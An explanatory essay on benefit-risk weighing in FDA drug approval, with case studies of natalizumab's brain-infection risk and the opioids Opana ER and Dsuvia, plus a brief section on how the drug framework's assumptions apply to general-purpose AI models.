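# Weighing benefit against risk in approval decisions, from medicines to general-purpose AI

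## How drug regulators weigh benefit against risk

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged the required test evidence and approved the sale. Medicines are the best-developed case. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section forbids anyone to introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on the applications. The FDA must find that the drug is safe and effective for the use on its label. Because nearly every drug harms somebody, regulators treat a drug as safe when its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms for a defined use, given the remaining uncertainty. This judgement is called the benefit-risk balance.

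The defined use, called the drug's indication, is the disease, patient group and manner of use for which the regulator approves it. An arthritis drug might be indicated for adults with severe disease that an older drug has failed to control. A doctor may still prescribe it off-label, to a teenager or for psoriasis, but the FDA's approval implies no finding about those uses. Efficacy means that a drug produces its claimed benefit in controlled tests, whereas effectiveness means that it does so in ordinary use, where patients skip doses and take other medicines. US drug law uses the term "effectiveness", but companies mostly prove efficacy before approval.

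### The laws of 1938 and 1962

Until 1938, no US law required a company to show a regulator anything before selling a drug. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the FDA historian Suzanne White Junod, describes the case of Banbar, a diabetes "cure" made of milk sugar and horsetail that diabetics were taking in place of insulin. The FDA seized it in the mid-1930s and charged the maker with fraud, which required proof that he knew the product was worthless. The maker produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched a sample of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The court still found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

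In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and sold the mixture without testing it on animals or people. The mixture killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied alcohol, and they contained none. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before marketing a drug. The default still favoured sale, because a company could go ahead if the FDA had not responded within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

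The 1938 act did not require proof that a drug worked. Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings, which began in the late 1950s as an investigation of drug prices, exposed the poor quality of drug research. William Goodrich, then the FDA's chief counsel, later recalled that companies would submit letters from doctors who had tried some samples and reported that eight patients "all got along fine". Kefauver's bill might well have failed without the thalidomide disaster. The sedative caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. The existing safety law had largely kept it out of the country, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had used that law to hold up the American application, but the disaster led Congress to require proof of efficacy as well. Both houses passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously, and President Kennedy signed them in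 October 1962, as the FDA recounted on their fiftieth anniversary.

The 1962 amendments require "substantial evidence" that a drug will have the effect its label claims, defined as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Junod points out that the legal bar was not high, since Congress did not require a preponderance of the evidence or proof that a new drug was better than existing ones. The rule was stricter about study methods. Testimony to Congress had established that a well-controlled study needed at least a comparison group, random assignment of patients and standard criteria for judging the result. In 1970 the FDA wrote into regulation that uncontrolled studies would not count, and it required positive results from at least two clinical studies before it would grant a hearing to a company defending an older drug. The amendments also ended the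 60-day default, so a company that hears nothing from the FDA must wait.

### Why "safe" means a balance

The Supreme Court explained how the two requirements fit together in a case about Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy made from fruit kernels. Terminally ill patients had sued for access, and an appeals court had agreed with them that "safe" and "effective" had no meaning for people who were going to die anyway. Justice Thurgood Marshall (1979), writing for a unanimous Court in *U.S. v. Rutherford*, rejected that reasoning. A drug is effective if it does what its sponsor claims, such as prolonging life, improving physical condition or reducing pain, even if it doesn't cure the disease. Few drugs are free of risk, so the FDA generally considers a drug safe when the expected therapeutic gain justifies the risk. Even a harmless drug can lead to death if it doesn't work and a patient takes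 it instead of one that does. Marshall noted that, for this reason, the FDA considered effectiveness when judging drugs for deadly diseases even before 1962. Junod reports that reviewers under the 1938 act rejected worthless cancer and diabetes products as "unsafe".

So efficacy enters the decision twice. A drug without substantial evidence of effect fails however mild its side effects, and if a drug passes that test, its efficacy counts as the benefit to be weighed against its risks. American law treats some other products differently. The FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's official history, records that the Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that causes cancer. Such a rule, called a risk ceiling, forbids risk above a set level whatever the benefits, so a regulator applying it does not weigh the two.

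### The framework, row by row

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, and specified that the framework did not change the criteria for approval. *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), the FDA's guidance for drug companies, explains how the agency uses the framework. Reviewers fill in a grid, and for each row they record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other.

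Drug regulators first consider who has the condition, how it progresses, how it affects patients' lives and how often it kills. They do this before assessing the drug because these facts determine how much harm is tolerable. The FDA is likely to accept less risk from a preventive medicine, since the people who take it may be healthy. The same rate of liver damage could be a minor drawback in a drug for a lethal cancer but a reason to refuse a drug for hay fever.

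Reviewers next consider the current treatments, including their limits and the patients they don't help. They also look at drugs that doctors use off-label for the condition and at non-drug treatments. The agency will accept more risk when no other treatment exists or when existing drugs leave some patients without help, and less when there are many milder options. The alternatives therefore affect the decision even though the law does not require a new drug to be better than they are. A company whose drug carries a serious risk may need to test it against an approved drug to show that patients would not be worse off taking the new one.

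In the benefit row, reviewers record the size of the effect with its confidence interval, how long it lasts, and whether it is spread evenly across patients or concentrated in a few who do very well. They also ask whether the trial measured something patients care about, such as survival. A surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, counts only as far as it predicts survival or relief. Reviewers then consider whether the result will apply to people the trial left out, such as older patients or those with several illnesses.

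In the row for risk and risk management, reviewers consider how severe each harm is, how often it occurs, whether it is reversible, and whether a doctor could foresee it. The trial's size limits what they can know about rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would mean a thousand cases among a million later users. (With n patients and a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n.) So the row also covers what the FDA can do after approval, such as putting a boxed warning on the label, ordering further studies, or requiring a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a safety programme that the company must run as a condition of sale. Natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, returned to the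 market under this kind of programme after its maker had withdrawn it.

The last row is the conclusion, where reviewers combine the findings from the earlier rows for the whole intended population. A drug with a serious risk can still be approved if the company can narrow the indication to a subgroup in which the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, or if a lower dose keeps most of the effect. Sometimes patients can tell within weeks whether a drug is helping, so those who don't benefit can stop before they run much risk. If none of this is possible, the agency may refuse a drug that some patients would knowingly choose. The guidance's example is a drug with a significant risk, little benefit for most patients, and no way to identify the few who would gain.

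Every row involves uncertainty, and how much the FDA tolerates depends on the disease. For a serious illness with no good treatment, it may accept smaller trials or approve a drug on earlier evidence, for instance through its accelerated approval pathway. For a mild illness with other treatments, it accepts less doubt about either benefit or harm. Even for rare and deadly diseases, a drug must still meet the standard of substantial evidence of effectiveness, and surveys showing that patients would accept the risk cannot make up for missing evidence.

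The FDA calls the assessment "a qualitative, subjective judgment", and its framework does not produce a score. Companies may submit models that combine benefits and harms on one scale, but the agency says the results inform its decision without determining it. This is reasonable, because four extra months of life and a one-in-500 chance of kidney failure have no common unit, and any conversion between them depends on somebody's values. The framework adds discipline by letting readers see which fact decided the outcome, so they can dispute that fact or the weight the reviewers gave it. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, works similarly. EU law bars authorisation where the risk-benefit balance is unfavourable, and the agency's reports list a drug's main good and bad effects, with their uncertainties, in an "effects table".

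### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a drug that does more harm than good, or it can refuse or delay one that would have helped. With the same evidence, reducing one error increases the other, so only better evidence can reduce both. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described one camp that thought the FDA approved drugs too readily and another that thought it rejected them too readily, with no obvious way to decide between them. Harm from an approved drug is easier to notice because the injured patients can be identified and often have lawyers, while people who die before a good drug is approved usually never learn that it was on its way.

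In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to estimate how much money the delay cost patients. He looked at new chemical entities, drugs with a formula not previously on the market. Companies introduced 41.5 of them a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. That fall alone does not show that the 1962 amendments reduced introductions, which had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. So Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 that explained each year's introductions by the size of the prescription market, spending on physicians and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and he attributed the whole shortfall, roughly 25 drugs a year, to the amendments. As a rough check, the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs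 as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

A fall in the number of new drugs would be a gain if the missing drugs were ineffective, so Peltzman estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. The new drugs introduced in a given year yielded an annual surplus of $51.9 million before the law and $9.9 million after. Treated as a permanent loss and discounted at 10 per cent, the $42 million gap comes to $420 million for every year the law was in force, or about 8 per cent of drug sales. He then subtracted the money that buyers no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. He reasoned that if false claims had misled doctors and patients before 1962, they would have abandoned the bad drugs within about four years, but the market shares of pre-1962 drugs barely changed. He estimated the waste on a year's new drugs at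 $0.4 million in their first year, against $43 million of genuine surplus. The net loss came to between $330 million and $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions. Peltzman warned readers to take these figures as orders of magnitude, and he left the law's effects on drug safety to a longer study.

Two years after publishing *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the *Journal of Political Economy* printed a critical exchange on it that opened with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975). A sympathetic notice in the magazine *Reason* had already predicted that the FDA's defenders would make the most obvious objection, that consumers' choices are not a good measure of whether a drug works. The objection is strong, as Banbar illustrates. Its customers kept buying it and wrote to thank the maker, then died of the disease it was supposed to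 treat. Many illnesses get better or worse by themselves, so a drug's users, and often their doctors, cannot tell from experience what it did, which is why researchers run controlled trials.

The review of older drugs supports the same conclusion. Congress had ordered the FDA to check the efficacy of every drug approved since 1938, and thirty panels of outside experts began the work in 1966. According to an archived FDA page, "literally thousands" of prescription items have since left the market or changed their labels. The count is the agency's own and combines withdrawals with label changes, and a drug without good evidence of efficacy may still work. Still, the count makes it hard to believe that buyers had already rejected nearly all the useless products by themselves.

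Peltzman's counterfactual is also open to doubt, because it rests on 15 annual observations and assumes that nothing else changed in drug research after 1962. Economists later used British companies more formally as a control group, to separate the law's effect from whatever was slowing innovation in both countries. The amendments do seem to have reduced the number of new drugs, but the finding that they prevented almost no waste does not seem solid, and the conclusion that they caused a large net loss depends on it.

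Critics have continued to complain about delay since the dispute over his numbers ended. Another Cato Institute article puts the estimated cost of developing a drug at $24 million by 1976, ten to twenty times the cost in the early 1960s. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy text, adds comparisons between countries and between off-label and approved uses. The off-label comparison is clever, because doctors do prescribe drugs for uses whose efficacy the FDA has never reviewed. But those drugs have already passed the agency's review for some other use, so the comparison is weak evidence about a market with no review at all. The more persuasive modern evidence comes from the pandemic. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". When a disease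 is spreading fast, each month of waiting does harm that a careful regulator ought to count.

### General-purpose models and the assumptions behind the drug balance

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build it into products its developer did not design. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions, and a bank may use it in customer service without customers noticing. Some reformers want developers to prove benefit before release, as drug makers must. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI policy, reviewed the FDA's functions and found much to admire in premarket review, chiefly that it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. It also found that the comparison with drugs has limits. The FDA and a company agree in advance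 on endpoints tailored to one indication, but nobody knows the full range of uses of a general-purpose model, so it is difficult to say what such a model should be safe and effective for.

That difficulty touches one of four assumptions regulators make when they weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, which is that the drug has a defined use. The label specifies who takes the drug, for what and at what dose, and the FDA weighs benefits and risks for those people. Other uses mostly fall outside the approval decision. An opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *American Pharmaceutical Association et al. v. David Mathews et al.* (1976) held that methadone, an opioid, was safe for its intended use even though people might use it in other ways. Requiring a doctor's prescription makes this tolerable, since most unintended uses then have to go through a trained person.

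They also assume that someone has measured the benefit. The final judgement may be qualitative, but it draws on an effect size from a controlled trial. Without one, a reviewer would have to weigh a known or suspected harm against a benefit the company only hopes for.

The patient who takes on a drug's risks is usually also the one who may benefit. Someone with arthritis, for example, can consent to a risk of liver damage for the chance of relief, and can stop if the treatment goes badly. The FDA already looks beyond the patient for vaccines, where it considers disease transmission, and for controlled substances such as opioid painkillers, where it counts misuse by people other than the patient. Economists and lawyers use the term "third-party harm" for harm to people who neither use a product nor benefit from it. With AI, the people at risk can routinely be different from those who benefit.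 AI Now notes that the "user" of a system is often the organisation that buys it, such as an employer screening applicants, while the applicants are affected by the result.

Regulators also assume that the harm is bounded. The 1937 elixir killed more than 100 people and thalidomide injured thousands of children, but both drugs harmed only the people who took them and the children they were carrying, and inspectors could collect the bottles. An imperfect trial is good enough when harm is limited in this way. Suppose a drug saves one patient in 50, and a trial of 3,000 people shows no fatal side effect. Even if the true rate of fatal reactions were one in 1,000, the highest the trial allows, the drug would save 20 people for each one it killed. This reasoning fails for a tail risk, a low-probability harm so large that it can dominate the expected total. If the feared event would kill a million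 people at once, testing that could rule out only probabilities above one in 1,000 would still allow an expected loss of 1,000 lives, and regulators could not wait for a first case to learn the rate.

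## A multiple sclerosis drug withdrawn and brought back

Regulators learned how often natalizumab (Tysabri) causes a deadly brain infection only after they had approved it. The FDA approved the drug for relapsing multiple sclerosis on 23 November 2004. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew it on 28 February 2005, and the FDA allowed it back under a restricted programme in June 2006. Researchers have measured both the benefit and the harm, so a reader can roughly repeat the FDA reviewers' calculation and see how later evidence changed the result.

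Multiple sclerosis is a chronic inflammation that damages the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. About 85 per cent of patients begin with a relapsing form, in which attacks of neurological symptoms alternate with partial or full recovery, and about half of these patients begin a slow, steady decline within ten years. These figures come from the FDA's *Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Multiple Sclerosis* (2006), a briefing document for the outside experts who advised the agency on the drug's return. The standard treatments at the time were three interferons and glatiramer acetate, which patients injected between once a day and once a week. Each cut relapses by about 30 per cent. Many patients stopped taking them or never started, some because they were afraid of injecting themselves. Natalizumab, an antibody given by infusion every four weeks, binds to white blood cells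 and probably works by keeping them out of the brain and spinal cord.

### What the AFFIRM trial measured

The main evidence came from a trial called AFFIRM, which the FDA's reviewers knew as Study 1801. *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis* (2006) reports that 942 patients were randomly assigned to receive infusions for more than two years, 627 of natalizumab and 315 of a placebo. The patients were between 18 and 50, had relapsed in the previous year and were taking no other drug for the disease, and most had never taken one. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting natalizumab, which matters because assessing relapses and disability depends partly on a doctor's judgement.

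Over two years, the natalizumab group had 0.235 relapses per patient per year and the placebo group 0.733, a reduction of 68 per cent. The investigators scored disability from 0, a normal examination, to 10, death from the disease. They counted patients as worse if their score rose by at least one point (1.5 for those who started at 0) and stayed up for 12 weeks. Seventeen per cent of patients got worse on natalizumab, compared with 29 per cent on placebo. The typical patient started at 2, and a one-point rise from there leaves a person walking normally, but a rise from 4 to 5 cuts the distance a person can walk without rest from 500 metres to about 200. The FDA reanalysed the data on both outcomes and got consistent results.

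The trial required patients to have had at least one relapse in the previous year, but the placebo group averaged only about 0.7 relapses a year during the trial. People tend to join trials after a bad spell, so without a placebo group doctors would have credited natalizumab with some of this improvement.

A second trial added either natalizumab or a placebo to interferon in 1,171 patients who had relapsed while on interferon. Adding natalizumab cut relapses by 55 per cent, and 23 per cent of patients on the combination got worse, compared with 29 per cent of those on interferon and placebo. The FDA normally wanted two years of data on a multiple sclerosis drug because it doubted that a one-year fall in relapses meant much by itself. It approved natalizumab on one-year results, through the accelerated pathway, because the effect was about twice that of existing drugs and because natalizumab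 also helped patients who had relapsed on interferon.

### Three infections and the rule of three

In February 2005 Biogen Idec told the FDA that two patients in the second trial had progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, or PML. The JC virus, which most people carry without harm, causes this infection. According to *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2025), the virus changes genetically, infects the cells that make the nerves' insulation, and persists because the immune system fails to control it in the brain. PML had no treatment and usually killed or severely disabled the patient.

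One of the two was a 46-year-old woman who had received 37 infusions. Her speech and coordination began to fail in November 2004, the month of the approval. Her doctors first took this for worsening multiple sclerosis, and she died in February. The other, a man of the same age, had received 28 infusions and survived the infection with severe disabilities. Biogen Idec then reviewed its trial records and found a third case, a 60-year-old man with Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation for which the company was also testing the drug. He had died in December 2003, apparently of a brain tumour, but the company re-examined the tissue slides and found PML. The FDA therefore knew of no cases when it approved natalizumab, although one patient had already died of the infection.

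Even a correct count of zero would have proved little. As in the earlier calculation for liver failure, if none of n patients suffers a harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 5 per cent, which is about −3.

About 1,100 multiple sclerosis patients had taken natalizumab for a year or more when the FDA approved it, according to *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by Jones and Katz of the agency's neurology division. A group that size had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of PML only if the risk was about one in 370 or higher. If the true risk was one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases was one in three. At that risk, a company would need 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance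 of seeing at least one case, and 30,000 if the harm were ten times rarer.

The rule of three also assumes that researchers watch patients for long enough. Both people with multiple sclerosis fell ill after more than two years on the drug, so even a one-year trial with 30,000 patients might have missed the danger. Biogen Idec submitted its two-year data in September 2005, seven months after the first two cases came to light. If the FDA had held to its usual requirement and waited for those data, it would very likely have known about the infection before it decided.

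### The sum for 1,000 patients

Between March and August 2005 Biogen Idec called back patients from its trials to look for more cases. Doctors examined 1,869 people with multiple sclerosis who had taken natalizumab, nearly all of whom had brain scans, and a similar review covered 1,220 people with Crohn's disease or rheumatoid arthritis. The company sent suspicious scans from 13 of the multiple sclerosis patients to three independent experts, including Tarek Yousry of the Institute of Neurology in London. None of those 13 patients had the infection. Yousry and colleagues published the review in 2006 and put the risk at roughly 1 case per 1,000 treated patients, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 because the estimate rests on only three cases. Berger (2006), in *Natalizumab and progressive multifocal leucoencephalopathy*, gave the same figure as the possible risk and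 predicted that other drugs which disturb the immune system in specific ways would cause similar rare infections.

AFFIRM's rates and this estimate give the following totals for 1,000 patients over two years.

| Outcome over two years | 1,000 on placebo | 1,000 on natalizumab | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relapses | about 1,470 | about 470 | about 1,000 fewer |
| Patients with lasting worsening of disability | 290 | 170 | 120 fewer |
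| Cases of PML | none expected | about 1 (0.2 to 2.8) | about 1 more |

The company's statisticians adjusted the relapse rates used here for differences between patients at the start of the trial. Dividing relapses by years of follow-up, without that adjustment, gives about 800 relapses avoided instead of 1,000. About eight patients in 1,000 would also have a severe allergic reaction. The comparison with placebo overstates natalizumab's advantage, since most patients could take interferon instead. If interferon cuts relapses by 30 per cent, natalizumab prevents about 560 more relapses than interferon, though the FDA's reviewers cautioned against comparing results across trials.

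On these numbers, 120 people avoid a lasting step towards disability for each person who gets the infection, and even at the top of the confidence interval the ratio is above 40 to one. The decision looks easy for someone whose disease is progressing quickly, but it is much less clear for a patient with few relapses and slight symptoms, who has less to gain and faces the same small chance of dying. In its briefing document, the FDA said it was unclear for which patients the balance was acceptable. All three patients who got the infection had also taken other drugs that affect the immune system, and the FDA did not think three cases were enough to settle whether natalizumab was dangerous by itself or only in combination with such drugs.

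### Why the FDA let it back

The agency put the question to its advisory committee in March 2006. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014), a talk by the FDA official Robert Temple, presents the hearing as a turning point. Patients who knew that the drug could kill them gave "powerful personal testimony" in favour of its return, which the committee endorsed unanimously. Trial data cannot settle how many avoided relapses make up for one death, and people who live with the disease are best placed to answer. Their testimony was persuasive because two large trials had already established that the drug worked. It is weaker evidence of what patients in general wanted, since those who come to a hearing to ask for a drug are unlikely to be a random sample.

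The FDA also changed who could have the drug. According to its *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* of 5 June 2006, patients had to take it by itself, and it was meant for those with relapsing disease who had done badly on other treatments or could not tolerate them. The committee had been divided over whether to reserve it for such patients, and the label's final wording was "generally recommended". No trial had measured the drug's effect in this group. AFFIRM had mostly tested it on people who had never taken a multiple sclerosis drug, and the second trial had tested it in combination with interferon, which the new label ruled out. The FDA therefore had to infer the effect from the patients in those two trials.

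Biogen Idec first proposed a voluntary safety programme, but made it compulsory for every patient and prescriber after the FDA objected. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres may handle the drug. Patients have a brain scan before they start so that doctors can later tell the infection from the disease. Doctors check them after three months, after six, and every six months after that. Before each infusion, staff go through a checklist with the patient, and if an answer is worrying they hold the infusion until the prescriber gives permission. If the centre doesn't send the checklist back, the company generally doesn't ship that patient's next dose. AI companies that offer a new model to selected customers first use a much looser version of this approach.

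Jones and Katz ended their presentation by asking of the programme, "Does it really help?" The programme enrols every American patient, so the FDA knows both the number of infections and the number of people treated, which it rarely knows for an ordinary drug. It is harder to establish whether the checks prevent infections or catch them early enough to save lives, because nobody ran a comparison group without the programme.

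### Sorting patients by risk

In 2008 doctors in Europe reported two new cases in patients taking only natalizumab for their disease, which ended the hope that the drug would be safe when taken alone. By June 2015 there were 566 confirmed cases worldwide and an estimated risk of 3.96 per 1,000 (confidence interval 3.64 to 4.30), according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*. That is four times the 2006 estimate and above the top of the 2006 confidence interval. The earlier calculation was sound, but a confidence interval only allows for chance variation among the patients studied, who had taken the drug for about 18 months on average. Later patients took it for much longer.

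The longer record also let the FDA and the company see which patients fell ill. The risk rose with time on the drug, especially after two years, and was higher in patients who had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system. A blood test for antibodies to the JC virus then identified people who had already been exposed to it. Temple gave these figures for patients who tested positive, based on cases up to September 2013.

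| Time on natalizumab | Cases per 1,000, no earlier immunosuppressant | Cases per 1,000, earlier immunosuppressant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 24 months | under 1 | 1 |
| 25 to 48 months | 3 | 13 |
| 49 to 72 months | 7 | 9 |

More recent estimates are somewhat higher for patients who test positive. A 2022 review, *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, puts their risk over six years at 17 per 1,000, or 27 per 1,000 if they have previously taken immunosuppressants. For patients who test negative, the risk is 0.07 per 1,000, about one in 14,000, so the overall average reflects the actual risk of few patients. Treating 1,000 antibody-negative patients would prevent as many relapses as in the earlier calculation and cause almost no infections. Patients who test negative can catch the virus later, so they need repeat tests.

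Among 1,000 antibody-positive patients who have taken immunosuppressants, there are 13 infections in the third and fourth years of treatment. If the drug still prevents lasting worsening in 120 of them over those two years, which AFFIRM was too short to test, the ratio of patients spared worsening to infections falls from 120 to one to about nine to one. By 2014 such patients could also choose from three fairly well-tolerated pills, and Temple expected that fewer people would need to take natalizumab's risk. A doctor can reasonably give the drug to one patient and advise another against it based on a blood test.

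### What the balance depended on

Natalizumab's benefits outweigh its risks in relapsing disease, but that conclusion cannot be carried over to other uses, even closely related ones. In a later trial called ASCEND, researchers gave natalizumab or a placebo to 889 people with secondary progressive multiple sclerosis, the steady decline that often follows the relapsing form. *What Have Failed, Interrupted, and Withdrawn Antibody Therapies in Multiple Sclerosis Taught Us?* reports that after two years the drug had made no difference on the main measure of disability, though patients taking it had fewer relapses and kept better use of their arms and hands. Those patients would run the risk of infection for much less benefit. A regulator could learn this because it considered one disease at a time, and each trial had a control group to show what would have happened without the drug.

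The harm was also unusually easy to count. PML had not previously been associated with multiple sclerosis, and doctors can confirm it by finding the virus in spinal fluid or brain tissue, so two cases were enough to raise the alarm. If natalizumab had instead caused one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients, detecting the increase would have taken a far larger trial, because the extra heart attacks would have been hard to tell from ordinary ones. Doctors still mistook one case of PML for a tumour and another for a relapse.

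As with most drugs, the people at risk were those who hoped to benefit and could decline, and their infection did not endanger anyone else. Biogen Idec could also stop the supply at once, and it did so in time. By the end of February 2005, about 7,000 people had received natalizumab on prescription, none more than three doses. A year later, the three confirmed cases were still all from the clinical trials. If the risk of one in 1,000 had applied in full from the first infusion, about seven of the prescription patients would have developed the infection.

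## Opioid painkillers and harm to people who are not patients

Unlike natalizumab, which endangered only the people who took it for their own illness, opioid painkillers also harm people who never had a prescription. A toddler may swallow a grandparent's tablets, a teenager may find some in the bathroom cabinet, or a patient may sell a few to someone who crushes and snorts them. Opioids such as oxycodone relieve severe pain, but they also cause euphoria and addiction, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. The FDA counts this third-party harm when it decides whether an opioid may be sold. Its decisions on Opana ER in 2017 and Dsuvia in 2018 were contested, and critics still disagree with the agency about how much the harm should matter.

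### Opana ER and the tablet that was hard to crush

The FDA approved Endo Pharmaceuticals' Opana ER in 2006 for patients with moderate to severe pain who needed an opioid around the clock for a long period. Each tablet held many hours' supply of the opioid oxymorphone and released it slowly. Crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once, and people who wanted a high snorted the powder.

In 2012 Endo replaced the tablet with a version meant to resist crushing and dissolving. According to the FDA's page *Oxymorphone (marketed as Opana ER) Information*, the agency had approved the new version in 2011 but refused to let Endo label it abuse-deterrent. Endo also asked the FDA to rule that it had withdrawn the old version for safety reasons, which would have forced generic copies off the market. The FDA refused. Endo had said that generic competition could cut its yearly sales by up to $135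 million, WGBH reported in *Dangers of Opana Opioid Painkiller Outweigh Benefits, FDA Panel Says* (2017).

The new tablet did discourage snorting, but many of the people who misused it began to inject it instead. In 2015, rural Scott County, Indiana, had an outbreak of HIV among people who had shared equipment to inject the drug. The FDA (2017) reviewed the data collected since the reformulation and found a significant shift from nasal abuse to injection. It linked injection of the new tablet to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a dangerous blood disorder. The agency later explained that when users need a large volume of liquid to get the drug out of a tamper-resistant tablet, they are more likely to share needles and other equipment, which can spread infection.

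In March 2017 the FDA asked two of its advisory committees, meeting jointly, whether the benefits of reformulated Opana ER still outweighed its risks. Eighteen members voted no, eight voted yes and one abstained. They were more divided about the remedy. The trade publication Scrip (2017) reported that some members wanted the drug off the market because injection had apparently increased and the drug offered patients no unique benefit. Others, according to Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS*, thought a new label and a strict safety programme would be enough. The lack of a unique benefit mattered a great deal. Other long-acting opioids treat the same pain, so most patients would lose little if Opana ER disappeared, and even a modest amount of extra harm to other people could then decide the matter.

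On 8 June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to withdraw Opana ER, the first time it had tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse. The agency had no new evidence that the drug worked less well for patients in pain. It changed its judgement mainly because of how people were using the tablets outside medical care. The FDA said it would begin formal proceedings if Endo refused, but the company agreed in July. As a result, no court had to decide whether a drug that is acceptably safe for patients who follow the label can be withdrawn because other people inject it.

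### What the FDA added to its framework

The FDA had by then asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, what more it could do about the opioid crisis. Their report, published in July 2017, a month after the Opana request, recommended that the agency consider an opioid's effects on patients' households and society as well as on patients. PharmTech's *FDA Publishes Guidance on Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019) reported that the FDA developed its draft guidance for opioid makers from the Academies' recommendations.

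The FDA's draft *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019) keeps the grid the agency uses for other drugs and still begins with patients who take the drug as directed. It then adds a comparison with painkillers already on sale, covering effectiveness, safety and practical advantages such as fewer interactions with other medicines. The largest addition is the drug's wider effect on public health, including misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among patients and non-patients. The draft specifically mentions children, teenagers and visitors in the patient's home.

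The FDA asks whether a tablet's size, colour or flavour might tempt a child, and whether a used skin patch still contains enough opioid to be dangerous. For a tamper-resistant product, it considers whether users might move from snorting to injecting, as they did with Opana ER. It also asks what the inactive ingredients would do to someone who injected or inhaled them. Clinical trials cannot answer most of these questions, so the agency tells companies to study how people misuse similar drugs, using emergency department visits, calls to poison centres, police data and internet forums.

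As with any drug, reviewers make a qualitative judgement, and the draft contains no numerical weights. They assess the public health effect relative to other available painkillers, so the relevant risk is the marginal risk, which is the risk a product adds to what existing products already create. A new opioid is not rejected just for being as dangerous as its competitors. The draft also keeps the usual rule that a new drug need not be better than existing ones.

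The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "woefully inadequate". Its *Comments on the FDA’s Draft Guidance for Industry* complained that the FDA had listed general factors it would consider without telling companies which specific evidence to collect. That is only partly fair, since the agency does name many sources of data on misuse. But it doesn't indicate what finding would lead it to refuse a drug. It also puts an adult who deliberately injects a tablet and a child who swallows one under the same heading, so a reader cannot tell whether it gives the two deaths equal weight. The FDA was also unsure about the superiority rule. It held a public hearing in September 2019 on standards for future opioids, and Hogan Lovells' *FDA issues benefit-risk framework for assessing opioid drug applications, announces public meeting* noted that the agency wanted views on requiring a "comparative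 advantage".

### Dsuvia: a new opioid when others already exist

The FDA had already faced these questions in 2018, when it considered AcelRx Pharmaceuticals' application to sell Dsuvia, a tablet three millimetres wide that dissolved under the tongue. It contained sufentanil, an opioid about ten times as strong as fentanyl. The argument for approval was that some patients need strong pain relief quickly when the usual ways of giving it are difficult. According to the American Hospital Association's *FDA approves new painkiller, discusses future consideration of new opioids* (2018), the tablet might be particularly useful for battlefield injuries and other severe trauma. A medic could give it to a wounded soldier without first finding a vein.

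On 12 October 2018 the advisory committee voted 10 to 3 that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks in acute pain. *FDA Approves New Opioid Opposed by Markey and Others* (Brennan, 2018) reported that the committee's own chair, Senator Ed Markey and Public Citizen opposed approval. Opponents considered the drug unnecessary because hospitals already had strong opioids. The tablet is also small and potent, which makes it easy to steal and to overdose on. Some of the FDA's advisers argued that it would inevitably reach illicit users and cause more overdose deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FDA approves a powerful new opioid* (2018).

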